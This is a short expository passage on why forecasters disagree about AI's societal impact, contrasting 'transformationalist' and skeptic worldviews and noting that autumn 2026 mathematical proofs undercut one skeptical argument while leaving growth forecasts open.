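Fisher and Severini think disagreements about whether AI will transform society depend less on technical facts than on beliefs about history. "Transformationalists" expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics" doubt it. The two sides disagree about whether a machine can be intelligent, how far back to look for patterns, and whether technology will speed up, continue steadily or stagnate. Transformationalists must be right about all three, so Fisher and Severini place the heavier burden of argument on them.

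Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) agree in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the dispute is between worldviews. They think it is hard to find middle ground between their position and *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly takes over research.

This explains why experts with the same information can disagree for years, but technical results can still settle some questions. In January 2025, Fisher and Severini reported a sceptical argument from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who thought that AI trained on human behaviour would not do better than people or reveal new insights. The proofs of autumn 2026 refuted that for mathematics, so forecasters who had expected AI to stall there had a reason to change their minds, whatever they believed about history.

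The proofs were much less informative about economic growth. Forecasts of growth still depend largely on whether the forecaster extrapolates from the steady growth of the last 150 years or from the acceleration over the last 10,000.
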